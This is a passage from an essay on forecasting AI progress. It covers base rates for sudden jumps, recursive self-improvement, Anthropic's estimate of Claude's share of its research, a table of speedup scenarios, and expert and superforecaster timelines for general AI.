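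The same commenter estimated how far a sudden rise in spending could push AI ahead of its trend. The largest AI projects cost about $100 million in 2020, while a secret American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. Because the computation in the largest projects had been growing about tenfold a year, such a programme would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. Even this extreme case falls short of a ten-year discontinuity, let alone the hundred-year one that Sempere's 30% refers to.

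Sempere's data support the 10%, but the other 20 points rest on his judgement alone. The 30% could still be right, since a forecaster can have good judgement without being able to explain it. He added that the estimates might apply only while humans are doing the research.

### When AI does the research

That condition affects every historical base rate, because people did all the underlying research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), whose company makes the Claude models, writes in *Import AI 458* that developers may soon build an AI that can develop its own successor, and that this would "utterly transform the economy". People call this process *recursive self-improvement*.

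Narayanan has become more cautious on this point. In earlier remarks quoted by O'Reilly, he said he and Kapoor did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual patterns. In July 2026 he said their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

Narayanan still doubts that an AI that built its successor would change everything at once. That description could fit a program that tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that help, which researchers have had for years, or a system that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects early versions to be best at making models faster and cheaper, because a computer can check those results automatically. Nobody knows how to test creativity that way. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for real-world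 tests, and testing a new medical treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This is the most direct measure of AI's role in developing AI. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside check would be valuable.

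Rising from 1% to 26% in six months is extremely fast, but it doesn't necessarily make research much faster. If the 26% is a share of the time research takes, and Claude does its part instantly, the other 74% still takes as long as before. Research then becomes at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace would require removing half of the time. Narayanan makes a similar point about software. He thinks writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job, so making that part instant would make engineers 1.5 times as fast.

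This limit is not strict, because AI can also run experiments that nobody would have had time for. These might speed up progress by more than the calculation allows, but they might also inflate the 26% without helping much.

The way AI companies work has changed, but so far the overall pace of AI progress shows little sign of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen at a steady rate since 2024, including during the months when Claude's share of Anthropic's research was growing.

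Suppose that AI did *all* the research, that each doubling of its ability also doubled the speed of research, and that the first doubling took 12 months. The pace of later progress would then depend on how much harder each doubling was than the one before.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
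| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. That is impossible, so something must eventually slow progress down, but a lot could happen first. In the bottom row, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

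The history of computer chips gives some idea of which row is realistic. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That period contained about 21 doublings, so each one needed only about 15% more research than the last. If AI were similar, its progress would speed up even faster than in the top row. But a chip twice as dense doesn't make a researcher twice as fast, and AI experiments need computing power, which better researchers can't create just by thinking. Both facts make the top row less likely than the chip record alone suggests.

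Forecasters can still use some base rates after this change if they restate them. A 0.1% yearly chance of a large jump, for example, is based on years in which humans did the research. If AI made research ten times as fast, and the chance of a jump depended on the amount of research, that chance would rise to about 1% a year. Delays in adopting a technology would change much less, at least where they depend on building things, passing laws or waiting for patients to recover.

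### 2050, or much sooner

Current forecasts of general AI vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts' median date for general AI was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, was 2047.

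These dates, including the 2050 median, assume that most of the panel's members will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. The panel gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of general AI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%, and an unconditional median would be later. To count as general AI, a system must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, so failing at even one such occupation disqualifies it.

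Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project expects general AI much sooner, with central dates within about the next decade. Its forecasters pay close attention to an earlier milestone, an AI that can do all the coding at an AI company, because they expect it to speed up later research. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

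The speed of that trend explains little of the gap. A horizon of 16 hours in the spring of 2026, the longest that METR considers reliable with its current tasks, would have to double seven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. At 4.25 months per doubling, that takes about two and a half years, until late 2028. At METR's slower rate since 2019, 196 days per doubling, it takes about three years and nine months, until around the end of 2029. The two dates are only a little more than a year apart, and both are about twenty years before 2050.

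Most of the disagreement must therefore be about something else. Someone could accept the whole trend and still choose 2050 if they expect an AI that can do a year-long software task to be unable to do many other jobs. Someone else could expect the trend to stop. The AI Futures forecasters think skill at software will help AI learn the other jobs, because it will speed up AI research.

A median date doesn't show how each expert reasoned, so it is hard to know how much of this comes from the choice of reference class. The class probably influences what people expect after the trend runs out. Someone who thinks of electricity will look for slow, expensive obstacles, while someone who thinks of Hanson's growth changes will find sudden acceleration easier to believe. However, electricity's forty years measure adoption, and the panel's question was about ability, so an expert who gave a later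 date because companies adopt technology slowly would be answering a different question.

Both groups' forecasts are also far above what the record of ambitious research goals suggests. Davidson's central estimate from that record was a 20% chance of general AI by 2100, and the panel's figure is 80%. Their definitions differ, but not enough to explain odds 16 times as high. The panel's experts look cautious beside the AI Futures Project, but they too have let what they know about AI outweigh that base rate.
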